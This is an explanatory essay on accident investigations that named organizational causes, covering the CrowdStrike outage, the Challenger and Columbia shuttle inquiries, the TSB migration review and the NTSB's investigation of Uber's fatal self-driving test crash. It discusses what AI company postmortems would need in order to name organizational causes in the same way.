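# Accident investigations that named organizational causes, and what AI company postmortems would need to do the same

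## Technical causes, organizational causes and who writes the report

An accident investigation is an inquiry into why something failed and how to prevent it from failing again. Aviation and spaceflight have long had official investigations. Software companies write postmortems, which are accounts of what went wrong in an incident, why, and what will change. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted this practice.

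A few official inquiries, including the one into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, have named an institution's schedule, habits and weak oversight as causes of a disaster. When AI companies write about their own failures, they more often explain a technical fault. The difference may be due to who writes the report, since a company will admit to a bug more readily than to a bad decision by its executives. Is that why AI postmortems stop at technical causes, and what would change that?

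### A faulty release, explained three ways

In July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's widely used security program crashed millions of Windows computers. The company published its postmortem, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), within three weeks. According to SecurityWeek's summary, one component approved the update after checking a set of inputs that did not match what a second component would receive. The second component then tried to read memory beyond the end of its data, which crashed the computer.

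SecurityWeek's summary also included another explanation, the absence of a specific test. CrowdStrike responded with upgraded and automated tests, more acceptance checks, and additional layers in its update deployment process.

The next question is why nobody had written the test. Suppose the team had a deadline, managers rewarded new features but not tests, and nobody outside the team could hold back a release. (These details are hypothetical, not findings about CrowdStrike.) The mismatch, the missing test and these organizational conditions could all help explain the crash, but each needs a different fix. Correcting the mismatch prevents this crash, and adding the test prevents similar ones. But if the deadline and the rewards don't change, the same team will eventually skip some other check.

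A technical cause is the physical or software fault that directly produced the failure. An organizational cause is a feature of how an institution is run, such as its deadlines, incentives or lines of authority, that made the failure likely or let it happen. A skipped check doesn't fit neatly into either category. "A test was missing" describes a gap in a procedure, and the natural response is to add the test. It becomes an organizational finding only when someone explains why the institution left the gap.

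In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) made a related distinction between active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a system, and their effects are immediate and usually short-lived. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions, which Reason called "resident pathogens", are weaknesses that designers, builders, procedure writers and top managers put into a system long before anything goes wrong. The decisions that create them are not necessarily mistakes. An organization can in principle find and repair latent conditions before an accident happens.

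Reason's category of latent conditions includes more than organizational causes. A bug that goes unnoticed in a program for months is a latent condition, but it is still a technical fault. Investigators can therefore trace an incident past the last human error to a latent condition without describing how the company is run.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former Secretary of State William P. Rogers. The commission found that the technical cause was the failure of seals in a joint between the two lower segments of the right solid rocket motor. The seals were supposed to hold back hot gas while the propellant burned.

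The seals were rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the motors for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The Commission traced the trouble back to a test in 1977, which left ample time to act. Engineers pressurized a motor case with water and saw the joint open where the design analysis had predicted it would close. Marshall engineers objected in writing, and a memo of January 1979 called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable", but the design stayed the same.

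Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inch, and nobody reported this at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. Late in 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, which made the primary ring a single point of failure. In March 1983, about a week before a launch, NASA waived the rule requiring a backup.

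When O-ring erosion turned up again in February 1984, engineers relied on Thiokol's calculation that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inch had still held pressure, which left a margin of about five percent. Because of that margin, damage that the design did not allow for was treated as within limits, and Marshall's problem report recorded no constraint on future launches.

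Erosion exceeded the limit on a flight in April 1985, when a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, and the backup ring eroded too. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, which formally halts launches until engineers solve a problem or justify flying with it. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, waived the constraint for six launches in a row. In December, Thiokol asked to have the problem closed in the tracking system, though it was still looking for a fix. When Rogers asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

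The night before Challenger's last launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with O-rings colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature in their flight experience. Their managers reversed the recommendation, and the Commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". The senior officials who approved the launch never learned of the objection. The flight data could have settled the argument, but managers that night compared only the flights with damage, which show no pattern by temperature. When the undamaged flights are included, the pattern is clear: all four launches at 63 degrees or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of twenty at 66 or above, and Challenger's joint was at 31 degrees.

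The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger case expecting to find misconduct. She recounts in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", but the records in the National Archives showed people who consistently followed NASA's decision procedures. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan named the pattern "normalization of deviance", in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standards because earlier ones did no harm.

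The cycle was much the same each time. Inspectors found damage on a recovered booster, someone logged it as a possible danger, engineers analyzed it, a review formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each time, people used the previous decision as their standard, so what counted as acceptable changed a great deal without anyone deciding to change it. The evidence was also harder to interpret then than it seems now. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that a flight with damage was often followed by one without, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Later, damage became so regular that engineers found the regularity reassuring.

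Vaughan described two other influences alongside this process. One was a culture of production, in which people at NASA had come to see meeting deadlines and budgets as part of doing good work. The other was structural secrecy, in which the layers of an organization can obscure how serious a problem is even when nobody means to hide it. In February 1985, Marshall's project office received an 18-page briefing on O-ring damage that named cold as a factor. By the time the subject reached the top-level review, it had been reduced to a single chart that did not mention cold.

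The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, had described the same history as "a kind of Russian roulette". Vaughan rejected the image in a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces, arguing that the engineering analysis and the safe returns had convinced people that it was safe to fly. The disagreement affects the remedy, because replacing managers helps if they knew they were gambling, but if they sincerely believed the analysis, their replacements will come to believe it too. Vaughan's account fits most of the record, but not every person in it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and a colleague, Robert Ebeling, opened an October memo with "HELP!" Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors, and told the Commission he had said so, "unfortunately, not to the right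 people".

Vaughan also criticized the Commission's report. It put the technical cause first, treated the launch decision as a "contributing cause" and, in her reading, gave NASA's organizational system no causal weight. It devoted a chapter to schedule pressure but blamed NASA's leaders for it, leaving out the White House and Congress, which set the agency's budget. Her criticism is somewhat harsh. The report's chapter on the O-rings is titled "An Accident Rooted in History", and the Los Angeles Times (1986) read the report as blaming management and a "non-responsive bureaucratic system". Vaughan, who later worked on the staff of the Columbia board, was also comparing the Commission's report with one she had helped write. But she seems to be right that the Commission didn't treat the organizational system as a cause. An inquiry can describe an organization's failings at length and still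 name only a seal and a bad decision as causes, and the remedies tend to address only what it names. NASA moved or retired the managers involved and rewrote its procedures, but its safety offices still depended for money on the programs they were supposed to check.

### Three kinds of report and six questions

A self-authored report is one that an organization writes and publishes about its own failure, as CrowdStrike did in its postmortem. In a commissioned review, outsiders investigate, but the organization chooses them and sets their scope and access. In an independent investigation, the organization does not control who investigates, their scope and access, or the final text.

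The labels are rough, so the table gives the usual answers to six questions that distinguish reports more precisely. Three of the questions use legal terms. Subpoena power is legal authority to compel documents or testimony. A redaction right is a company's contractual power to remove material from an outsider's report before publication. Protected testimony means witness statements that the law or an agreement bars from use in discipline or litigation, so that an engineer can describe a shortcut without risking their job.

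| Question | Self-authored report | Commissioned review | Independent investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the investigators? | The company, from its staff | The company, from outside | A government or a standing agency |
| Who pays? | The company | The company | Usually the public |
| Who sets the scope? | The company | The company, by contract | A statute or an official order |
| What can they compel? | Whatever management tells staff to hand over | What the contract allows | Documents and testimony, given subpoena power |
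| Who controls the text? | The company | Depends on the contract, which may include a redaction right | The investigators |
| How is testimony protected? | By company policy, if at all | By contract or legal privilege | By statute, where one exists |

A commissioned review can go further in naming organizational causes than the table might suggest. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved five million customers to a new computer platform, largely in one step, and many could not reach their accounts. The law firm Slaughter and May reviewed the failure for the bank and found inadequate testing and faults in the configuration of two data centers. According to Tech Monitor, the review also made an organizational finding about the firm's own clients, TSB's board, which had never substantively discussed whether a one-step move was wise. Data Center Dynamics reported a further finding, that testers had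 covered only one of the two data centers and board members did not know. In BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, Paul Pester, who had been chief executive and a board member, cited this to argue that the board could not have seen the trouble coming.

The Rogers Commission was only partly independent. Reagan set it up because a NASA inquiry might look like a whitewash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe* (1986), though Rogers assured reporters that the investigation was "not adversarial". Reagan picked the members. His executive order, reproduced by the Reagan Library (1986), set a broad scope, the "probable cause or causes of the accident", and allowed 120 days. It also made NASA responsible for the Commission's funds, facilities and support staff. Federal agencies had to supply information on request, but the Commission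 had no subpoena power, only a White House assurance that Reagan would grant it if necessary. The order gave NASA no right to change the report's text and gave witnesses no protection.

The Commission started out overseeing NASA's inquiry and became more independent through its own actions. On February 10 it learned in closed session that Thiokol had at first recommended against the launch. Within the week it had asked NASA to keep everyone involved in the launch decision off the agency's internal teams, and its members had begun their own investigation. They and their staff interviewed more than 160 people. If they had remained overseers, they would have relied on analysis from some of the people whose judgment was in question.

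Factors other than authorship may also explain which causes a report names. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the model of causation behind an analysis shapes its results. An engineer who has learned to trace every crash to a line of code will probably do so regardless of employer. Time and audience matter too. CrowdStrike was writing within weeks, for customers who wanted to know whether their computers would crash again. Comparing reports by different authors on the same failure would help separate these explanations. The 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face roughly allows this comparison, because the company's own report and an outside review covered the same events.

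## The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003

In 2003, the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia named NASA's organization as a cause of the accident. Seventeen years earlier, the Rogers Commission had described the organization at length but named a seal and a bad decision as the causes of the Challenger accident. The Columbia board had 13 members, a staff of more than 120 and the help of about 400 NASA engineers. In nearly seven months, they examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews.

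The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) identifies the physical cause as a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003. The foam struck the front edge of the left wing and breached the heat shielding. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, superheated air flowed through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven astronauts.

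The board began examining the organization before it had proof that the foam had damaged the wing. In mid-May its chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, still had no hard evidence of the damage, but one of the board's four working groups was already studying NASA's history, budget and culture.

### How a safety problem became a maintenance job

NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but debris hit the shuttle on every flight. The foam that destroyed Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation over one of the fittings that held the shuttle to the tank. The board found that foam had come off that spot on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, including Columbia's last, or about one flight in ten.

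NASA classified the first known foam loss, in June 1983, as an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant that a NASA office had to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Workers repaired the shuttle's heat tiles and managers closed the anomaly, though the paperwork did not mention preventing more foam loss. By the end of 1990, NASA was calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair to be done between flights. In March 1992, a shuttle flew before anyone had closed the foam anomaly from the previous mission.

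That June the ramp shed a piece about 26 inches long, and inspectors found the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another wrote that foam loss was not a safety issue. The two claims differ because an accepted risk is still a danger, one that someone has decided to take. Over time, managers seem to have confused them. Nobody noticed two further losses, in 1992 and 1994, until the board told NASA to review its film.

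The last warning came in October 2002, when ramp foam gouged the insulation on one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, as managers had done with every earlier ramp loss they knew about. This time the managers instead assigned an "action", which did not delay launches, to find the cause. They set its due date after the next flight and later moved it past Columbia's.

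At the readiness review for that next flight, the tank's project manager argued that the tank was safe to fly, with "no new concerns (and no added risk)". The argument relied partly on the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the same area would not shed foam, although nobody had fixed anything. The board's count implies about 90 percent. The documents for Columbia's readiness review don't discuss the October foam loss.

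The board used Vaughan's term, normalization of deviance, for this history. It also found a near miss that NASA had handled better. In December 1988, debris from a booster damaged Atlantis, and on the second day of the flight Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. After landing, inspectors counted 707 dings and one missing tile. The mission's commander told the board that the shuttle might have burned through if there had not happened to be a thick aluminum plate under the missing tile. In 2003 NASA again knew about a strike by the second day. Columbia carried no robotic arm, so its managers needed another way to inspect the damage, but they decided not to inspect it.

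### The Node 2 deadline

During the investigation, several NASA employees mentioned the date February 19, 2004 without being asked. On that day, more than a year after Columbia's launch, a shuttle was due to carry up Node 2, a section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was over budget and behind schedule. If NASA missed the date, it risked losing White House and congressional support for expanding the station.

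The date looked realistic when managers approved it in 2001. Delays then used up the slack in the schedule, until meeting the date would require ten launches in less than 16 months. Columbia had never flown to the station, but managers planned to refit it for station missions as soon as it landed, to relieve the other shuttles.

Schedule pressure matters to an investigator when it changes what evidence people seek, report or act on. Witnesses disagreed about whether there was any schedule pressure. Senior managers said there was definitely none. Employees in the shuttle and station programs described a fixation on Node 2, and some had begun to worry about safety. The board concluded that "the weight of evidence" supported the employees.

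Much of that evidence was NASA's own paperwork. The program managers briefed NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, every month, and typically more than half of their slides were about the days of margin left before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch date. To make up time, the programs had dropped or deferred some tests, scheduled work over the winter holidays and arranged to hire a third shift. Seven flight controllers lacked current certification during Columbia's mission, and five of them were on the roster for the next one. By December 2002 the managers estimated that the launch would be one to two months late, but their summary slide still read "Program Target Remains 2/19/04".

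The documents show that there was schedule pressure, but it is harder to show that the pressure changed how anyone handled the foam. Managers had a reason to keep flying after the October strike, because a long delay would have kept a station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and pushed Node 2 past its scheduled date. The board was more cautious about whether this affected their choices, and found only that the schedule "may have begun to influence managers' decisions".

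The evidence from Columbia's flight is stronger. On January 21, with the shuttle in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, reviewed the argument for flying that managers had accepted in October. She emailed Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager: "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Neither had questioned the argument at the October review, which both attended. Ham was also responsible for preparing the next launch, and the board concluded that most of her questions about the foam concerned that launch, not Columbia.

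### Unmet requests for pictures

NASA's photo analysts spotted the strike the day after launch. One tracking camera had lost the shuttle, a second was out of focus and a third showed only the top of the wing. Bob Page, the analysts' chair, therefore asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. He went to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to request military images. His was the first of three such requests by NASA engineers or managers. The board counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

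O'Keefe explained the procedure to senators on May 14, 2003, in a hearing transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Space Shuttle Columbia Investigation* (2006). The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which supplied satellite pictures, would help if asked, but NASA had to say how urgent the request was. Mission managers had judged that the foam did not endanger the flight, so NASA had "no basis upon which to determine an urgency".

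This reasoning was circular because engineers wanted the pictures to find out whether there was an emergency, but the procedure gave their request priority only if there already was one. Gehman told the same hearing that some of the people making decisions had not understood how the images could help them. He blamed "bureaucratic and administrative missed signals" rather than any single person. He could not say whether pictures would have made a difference.

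The engineers assessing the damage had little direct connection to Ham's team, and their charter was "fuzzy". The board considered this separation the most compelling reason for the poor communication during the flight.

### Safety staff without money or authority

NASA had safety staff whose job was to challenge decisions like these, but the board found that they frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis. The 99 percent estimate had come from their headquarters office. In its first briefings, NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem.

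The board attributed the safety staff's silence to their source of funding and their limited power to stop work. After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from its programs. NASA created the office in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority, and the programs still paid for most of the safety work at the field centers.

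Outside reviewers had repeatedly warned NASA about weaknesses in how it managed safety. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that NASA lacked "an independent and effective safety organization". In 1999 a review team warned that the shuttle program was using past success to justify accepting more risk. A 2002 task force found that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the power to halt a mission. After the board published its report, NASA's own follow-up review repeated, in a chapter called *Organizational Structure*, that the agency's safety and engineering organizations "lack authority and independence".

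### The organizational cause and the echoes of Challenger

The board drew these findings together in a formal statement that the accident's organizational causes were "rooted in the Space Shuttle Program's history and culture". It listed the compromises made to win approval for the shuttle, years of tight budgets, schedule pressures, and the treatment of an experimental vehicle as a routine one. It also listed practices that NASA had let develop, including relying on past success instead of testing, barriers that stifled dissent, and an informal chain of command that operated outside the rules. The board concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident as the External Tank foam".

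"As much" is a judgment, since nobody can measure shares of a cause, but the board's argument about remedies helps explain it. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), a part of the board's report, argues that when investigators stop at the broken part and the person closest to the failure, the result is a repair and some retraining, and everyone believes the problem is solved. Unless NASA changed how it managed the shuttle, the board had "no confidence" that other corrective actions would make it safer.

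NASA had already tried the narrower remedy after Challenger, when it redesigned the joint, appointed new directors at three centers and reorganized the shuttle program. But the board found that three of the old practices had returned by the eve of the Columbia accident: too little concern about departures from expected performance, a silent safety program, and schedule pressure. The heading "Echoes of Challenger" in the report's eighth chapter refers to this recurrence. The phrase came from the astronaut Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries.

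The histories of the foam and the O-rings match closely. In each, a part did something its design did not allow, the shuttle came home safely, and people cited its safe return as a reason to fly again. Marshall repeatedly waived its launch constraint on the O-rings, and in 2002 managers avoided a comparable obstacle by classifying the foam loss as an "action". Preparing shuttles under the plan for late 2003 and early 2004 would have taken about as much work as it did just before the Challenger accident.

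The board argued that NASA's culture had outlasted the reorganization, not that NASA ran the shuttle the same way in both periods. It also argued that some causes were beyond NASA's control. Over the previous decade, the shuttle's budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power, while the agency kept up an ambitious program that the White House and Congress had not fully funded. Vaughan had criticized the Rogers Commission for leaving them out. She testified to the Columbia board in April 2003, and its report includes both institutions.

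Two accidents are a small sample. Gehman acknowledged this in Spaceflight Now's *No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public* (2003), calling it "an intellectual weakness" to keep citing the O-rings and the foam against NASA without an "exhibit C, D and E". The reviews of 1990, 1999 and 2002 partly address this problem, because they described the same weaknesses at NASA before Columbia's last flight.

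### How the board became independent

The board began as a NASA body. After Challenger, NASA had written a contingency plan for another shuttle loss, and O'Keefe activated an investigating board under that plan about 90 minutes after Columbia's last signal. The plan filled seven seats by job title, as the board recounts in an appendix, *The Investigation* (2003). Six went to military and transportation officials, mostly safety specialists, and one to a NASA official. O'Keefe chose Gehman to lead them.

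Members of Congress objected that the charter left NASA in control, and Gehman's board also wanted it rewritten. NASA revised it on February 6. The next day, Representative Bart Gordon sent President Bush a list of what was still wrong. The list appears in SpaceRef's *Gordon Says Columbia Commission Changes Short of Goal* (2003). At a hearing on February 12, Representative Sherwood Boehlert said that the charter's words had to "match everyone's intent". According to a NASA statement carried by SpaceNews, O'Keefe amended the charter again that day so that the board would not have to coordinate with NASA or await its approval. He signed the final version on February 18. The table compares the clauses that Gordon quoted with the text in SpaceRef's *Space Shuttle Accident Investigation Board Charter Amended* (2003).

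| Subject | Charter of February 6 | Charter published February 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | NASA's | The board's own |
| Timetable | Coordinated with the NASA administrator | The board's choice |
| Drafting of the final report | By task force members drawn from NASA | By the board, with the task force's help if wanted |
| Support staff | NASA employees | NASA employees or outsiders, as the board chose |
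| Who receives the report | The NASA administrator | The public, when and how the board chose |

The board also added five members from outside government, including a Nobel laureate in physics, a former secretary of the Air Force, and Ride, and reached 13 members on March 5. It hired its own investigators and set up a technical team to decide when NASA's analysis needed an independent check. The board would not keep its records on a NASA database, so the Justice Department built it a separate document server.

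On February 25 Gehman asked O'Keefe, with good reason, to remove the top shuttle managers involved in the flight from the investigation. *Accident board takes over as single authority in probe* (Harwood, 2003) reported that less than three weeks earlier Dittemore had told reporters he personally did not believe foam could have done enough damage to destroy the shuttle. O'Keefe reassigned several people, and the two NASA officials who had sat with the board as non-voting representatives went back to their regular jobs.

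No statute made the board independent, so O'Keefe, the head of the agency under investigation, had to agree to each of these steps. The board gained its independence because Gehman asked for it, Congress pressed for it, and O'Keefe was willing to sign.

### Money, secrecy and blame

Gordon continued to call NASA's appointment of the board the "original mistake" in a statement that SpaceNews published. In May the Orlando Sentinel reported that NASA had hired the five outside members as employees. In Secrecy News' *Shuttle Accident Board Erodes Open Meeting Law* (2003), Steven Aftergood argued that this let the board avoid a federal law requiring advisory panels to meet in public. The board said NASA hired the members because federal employees have legal protection if sued over their work. It also considered the law's formalities unworkable for a full-time investigation, but still held public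 hearings and press briefings.

Gehman addressed the question of funding by telling the Senate Commerce Committee, "NASA does not pay our salaries; you pay our salaries." Congress had appropriated $50 million, and NASA kept the accounts. The board's findings are better evidence of its independence, because they traced the pressure over Node 2 to the headquarters of O'Keefe, who had appointed the board. Aftergood's objection is harder to dismiss. Even if everyone involved acted with integrity, closed meetings shut out journalists and engineers who might have corrected the board during the investigation.

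The dispute over witnesses was sharper. The board promised them confidentiality, as military safety investigators do, because people who have made mistakes or know of others' negligence often fear dismissal or prosecution. Witnesses did not testify under oath, and only board members and a few staff could read their statements. Gehman maintained that the Rogers Commission could never have learned as much, and said his investigators would corroborate any accusation before including it in the report.

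Robert Hotz, who had served on the Rogers Commission, told the Orlando Sentinel, "Secret testimony is bullshit in an accident investigation." Gordon told CNN (2003) that the earlier commission had done very well without secret testimony, though he was willing to let witnesses' names stay secret. Hotz and Gordon had a point, since the Challenger inquiry got damaging admissions from named Thiokol engineers. But the chapter on Node 2 relies on unnamed employees who contradicted their superiors, and few of them would probably have done so on television. The board also checked their accounts against schedules, slides and emails, as Gehman had promised.

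Congress wanted to read the board's interviews, which numbered about 200. According to Gordon's statement in SpaceNews, Gehman first told senior members of the House Science Committee that he would share information from the interviews, then wrote that the committee would not have access. The two sides reached an agreement in June, and SpaceNews' *Agreement Reached With Gehman Board* (2003) sets out the terms. The chairman and senior minority member of each oversight committee could read every statement in full, give other members access, and name up to four staff each. They could take notes but could not keep copies or release anything that would identify a witness. The House leaders signed but denied that they had to, arguing that only executive privilege could keep such material from Congress. The witnesses' protection from Congress therefore depended on a one-time agreement.

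Others objected that nobody would be held personally responsible for the accident. The charter barred the board from deciding culpability, legal liability or discipline. The board named Ham, Dittemore and other managers in its report and printed some of their emails, but did not say what should happen to them. It replied that a separate investigation could determine personal responsibility, and left that to NASA and Congress. It promised to alert both if it found criminal activity or willful negligence.

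The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before flying again, according to Universe Today's *Columbia Accident Report Released*. Most of those 15 dealt with the physical cause, such as stopping the foam loss and inspecting the shuttle in orbit. Although the board gave organizational and physical causes equal weight in its diagnosis, NASA needed only a detailed plan for the organizational changes before the next launch and could make the changes later. One board member, Brigadier General Duane Deal, complained that the report had buried or dropped tougher recommendations on problems such as corroded parts and brittle bolts, as Warwick reported in Flight International.

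Boehlert opened the first hearing on the report on September 4, 2003. According to the transcript in the House Science Committee's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), he was concerned that NASA "may already be rushing to meet unrealistic launch dates".

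## The NTSB and Uber's fatal test-car crash, 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transportation accidents in the United States, has been independent by law since 1974, whereas the Columbia board had to negotiate its independence with the agency it was investigating. In 2018 the NTSB began investigating a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the company's automated driving system. Investigators had to explain both the experimental software and the company testing it on public roads.

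### A permanent investigator

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation. The department also had regulatory duties, so an accident could expose its own mistakes. In 1974 Congress therefore passed the Independent Safety Board Act, which made the board a separate agency. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* reprints Congress's reasoning that an investigator has to be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency.

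Under section 1111 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, *General organization*, the NTSB has five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent for five-year terms. No more than three may come from one political party, and at least three must have expertise in a field such as accident reconstruction or human factors. The president may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Under section 1113, the board can subpoena witnesses and evidence, and it can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena if someone refuses to comply.

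Section 1134, in the U.S. Code's *Civil aircraft accident investigations*, lets NTSB investigators enter an accident site and inspect any related record, process or facility. Only the board may decide how to test the evidence, who runs the test and who watches. But it has no power to regulate or bring enforcement actions, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), so it can only recommend changes. By the board's count, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed.

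Companies under investigation take part through the NTSB's party system. The board invites organizations to become parties if their staff, products or operations were involved in the accident and they can supply technical knowledge. Their specialists join working groups led by NTSB investigators, where they help collect facts and check the group's factual report for errors, but they do not write the analysis. A party may send the board proposed findings, but it cannot send lawyers or insurers to represent it. In the Tempe case, the parties were Uber's unit, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation.

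The NTSB puts its factual reports in a public docket, so anyone could compare the evidence with the board's conclusions. An NTSB investigator chaired the group that produced one of the Tempe reports, the 16-page *Vehicle Automation Report*. The NTSB released its investigators' findings about two weeks before the board met, so KPBS (2019) could already report that the software had not recognized a jaywalking pedestrian.

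The members then vote on the findings, the recommendations and the probable cause, the board's formal statement of why the accident happened. This statement assigns no legal liability. Since 2018 members have been able to discuss a case in private, but they may not vote there. Three members, the minimum needed to act for the board, adopted the Tempe report on November 19, 2019.

Section 1154 of the U.S. Code bars any part of a board report from use in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Courts can apply this strictly. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a party said it wanted only the report's factual information, but the judge excluded the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. The rule makes it somewhat easier for a company to cooperate, because people suing the company cannot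 use the board's conclusions about it as evidence.

### What the software detected

Shortly before 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a Tempe road. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. A Volvo SUV running Uber's self-driving software was approaching at about 45 mph. Its operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

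The SUV had cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When the software detected an object, it assigned a category such as vehicle, bicycle, or pedestrian. It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of objects in that category. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane. An object in the category "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time an object's category changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

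The table follows the record in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Category | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and traveling along the next lane |
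| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the SUV's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; emergency; start of one-second braking suppression |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | End of suppression; audible alert; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software did not recognize that she was crossing the road because it kept changing her category and discarding the earlier positions that showed her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted her crossing at first, because it did not account for the possibility that pedestrians away from a crosswalk might cross. It could predict that only after consistently tracking someone as a pedestrian.

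The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had designed it to do this whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (about 0.71 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. The delay gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

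After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable in experimental software, but it objected to combining the delay with not braking hard when the car could no longer avoid a crash.

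Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo had solved both engineering problems by the time Uber resumed road tests nine months after the crash.

### One operator and no safety plan

Volvo's system was off and Uber's software would not brake hard, so avoiding a crash depended on the person in the driver's seat. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record anything unusual on a laptop. A new tablet made the recording simpler, and in September and October the company gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that this let it run more test cars. Other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according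 to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB found that the second person had also been a safeguard who might spot a hazard and would remind the operator to pay attention. Working alone, the operator had more to do and occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on a personal phone. She looked down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

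Uber had a camera pointed at the operator and a rule against using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking that rule, fired nine of them and retrained the rest. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, and nobody had reported her. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed her videos before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a reward for her work in the last quarter of 2017.

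Uber's unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was responsible for safety as an extra duty. The unit mostly didn't enforce its drug-testing policy, which called for a test after a crash. The supervisor who came to the scene never asked the operator to take one.

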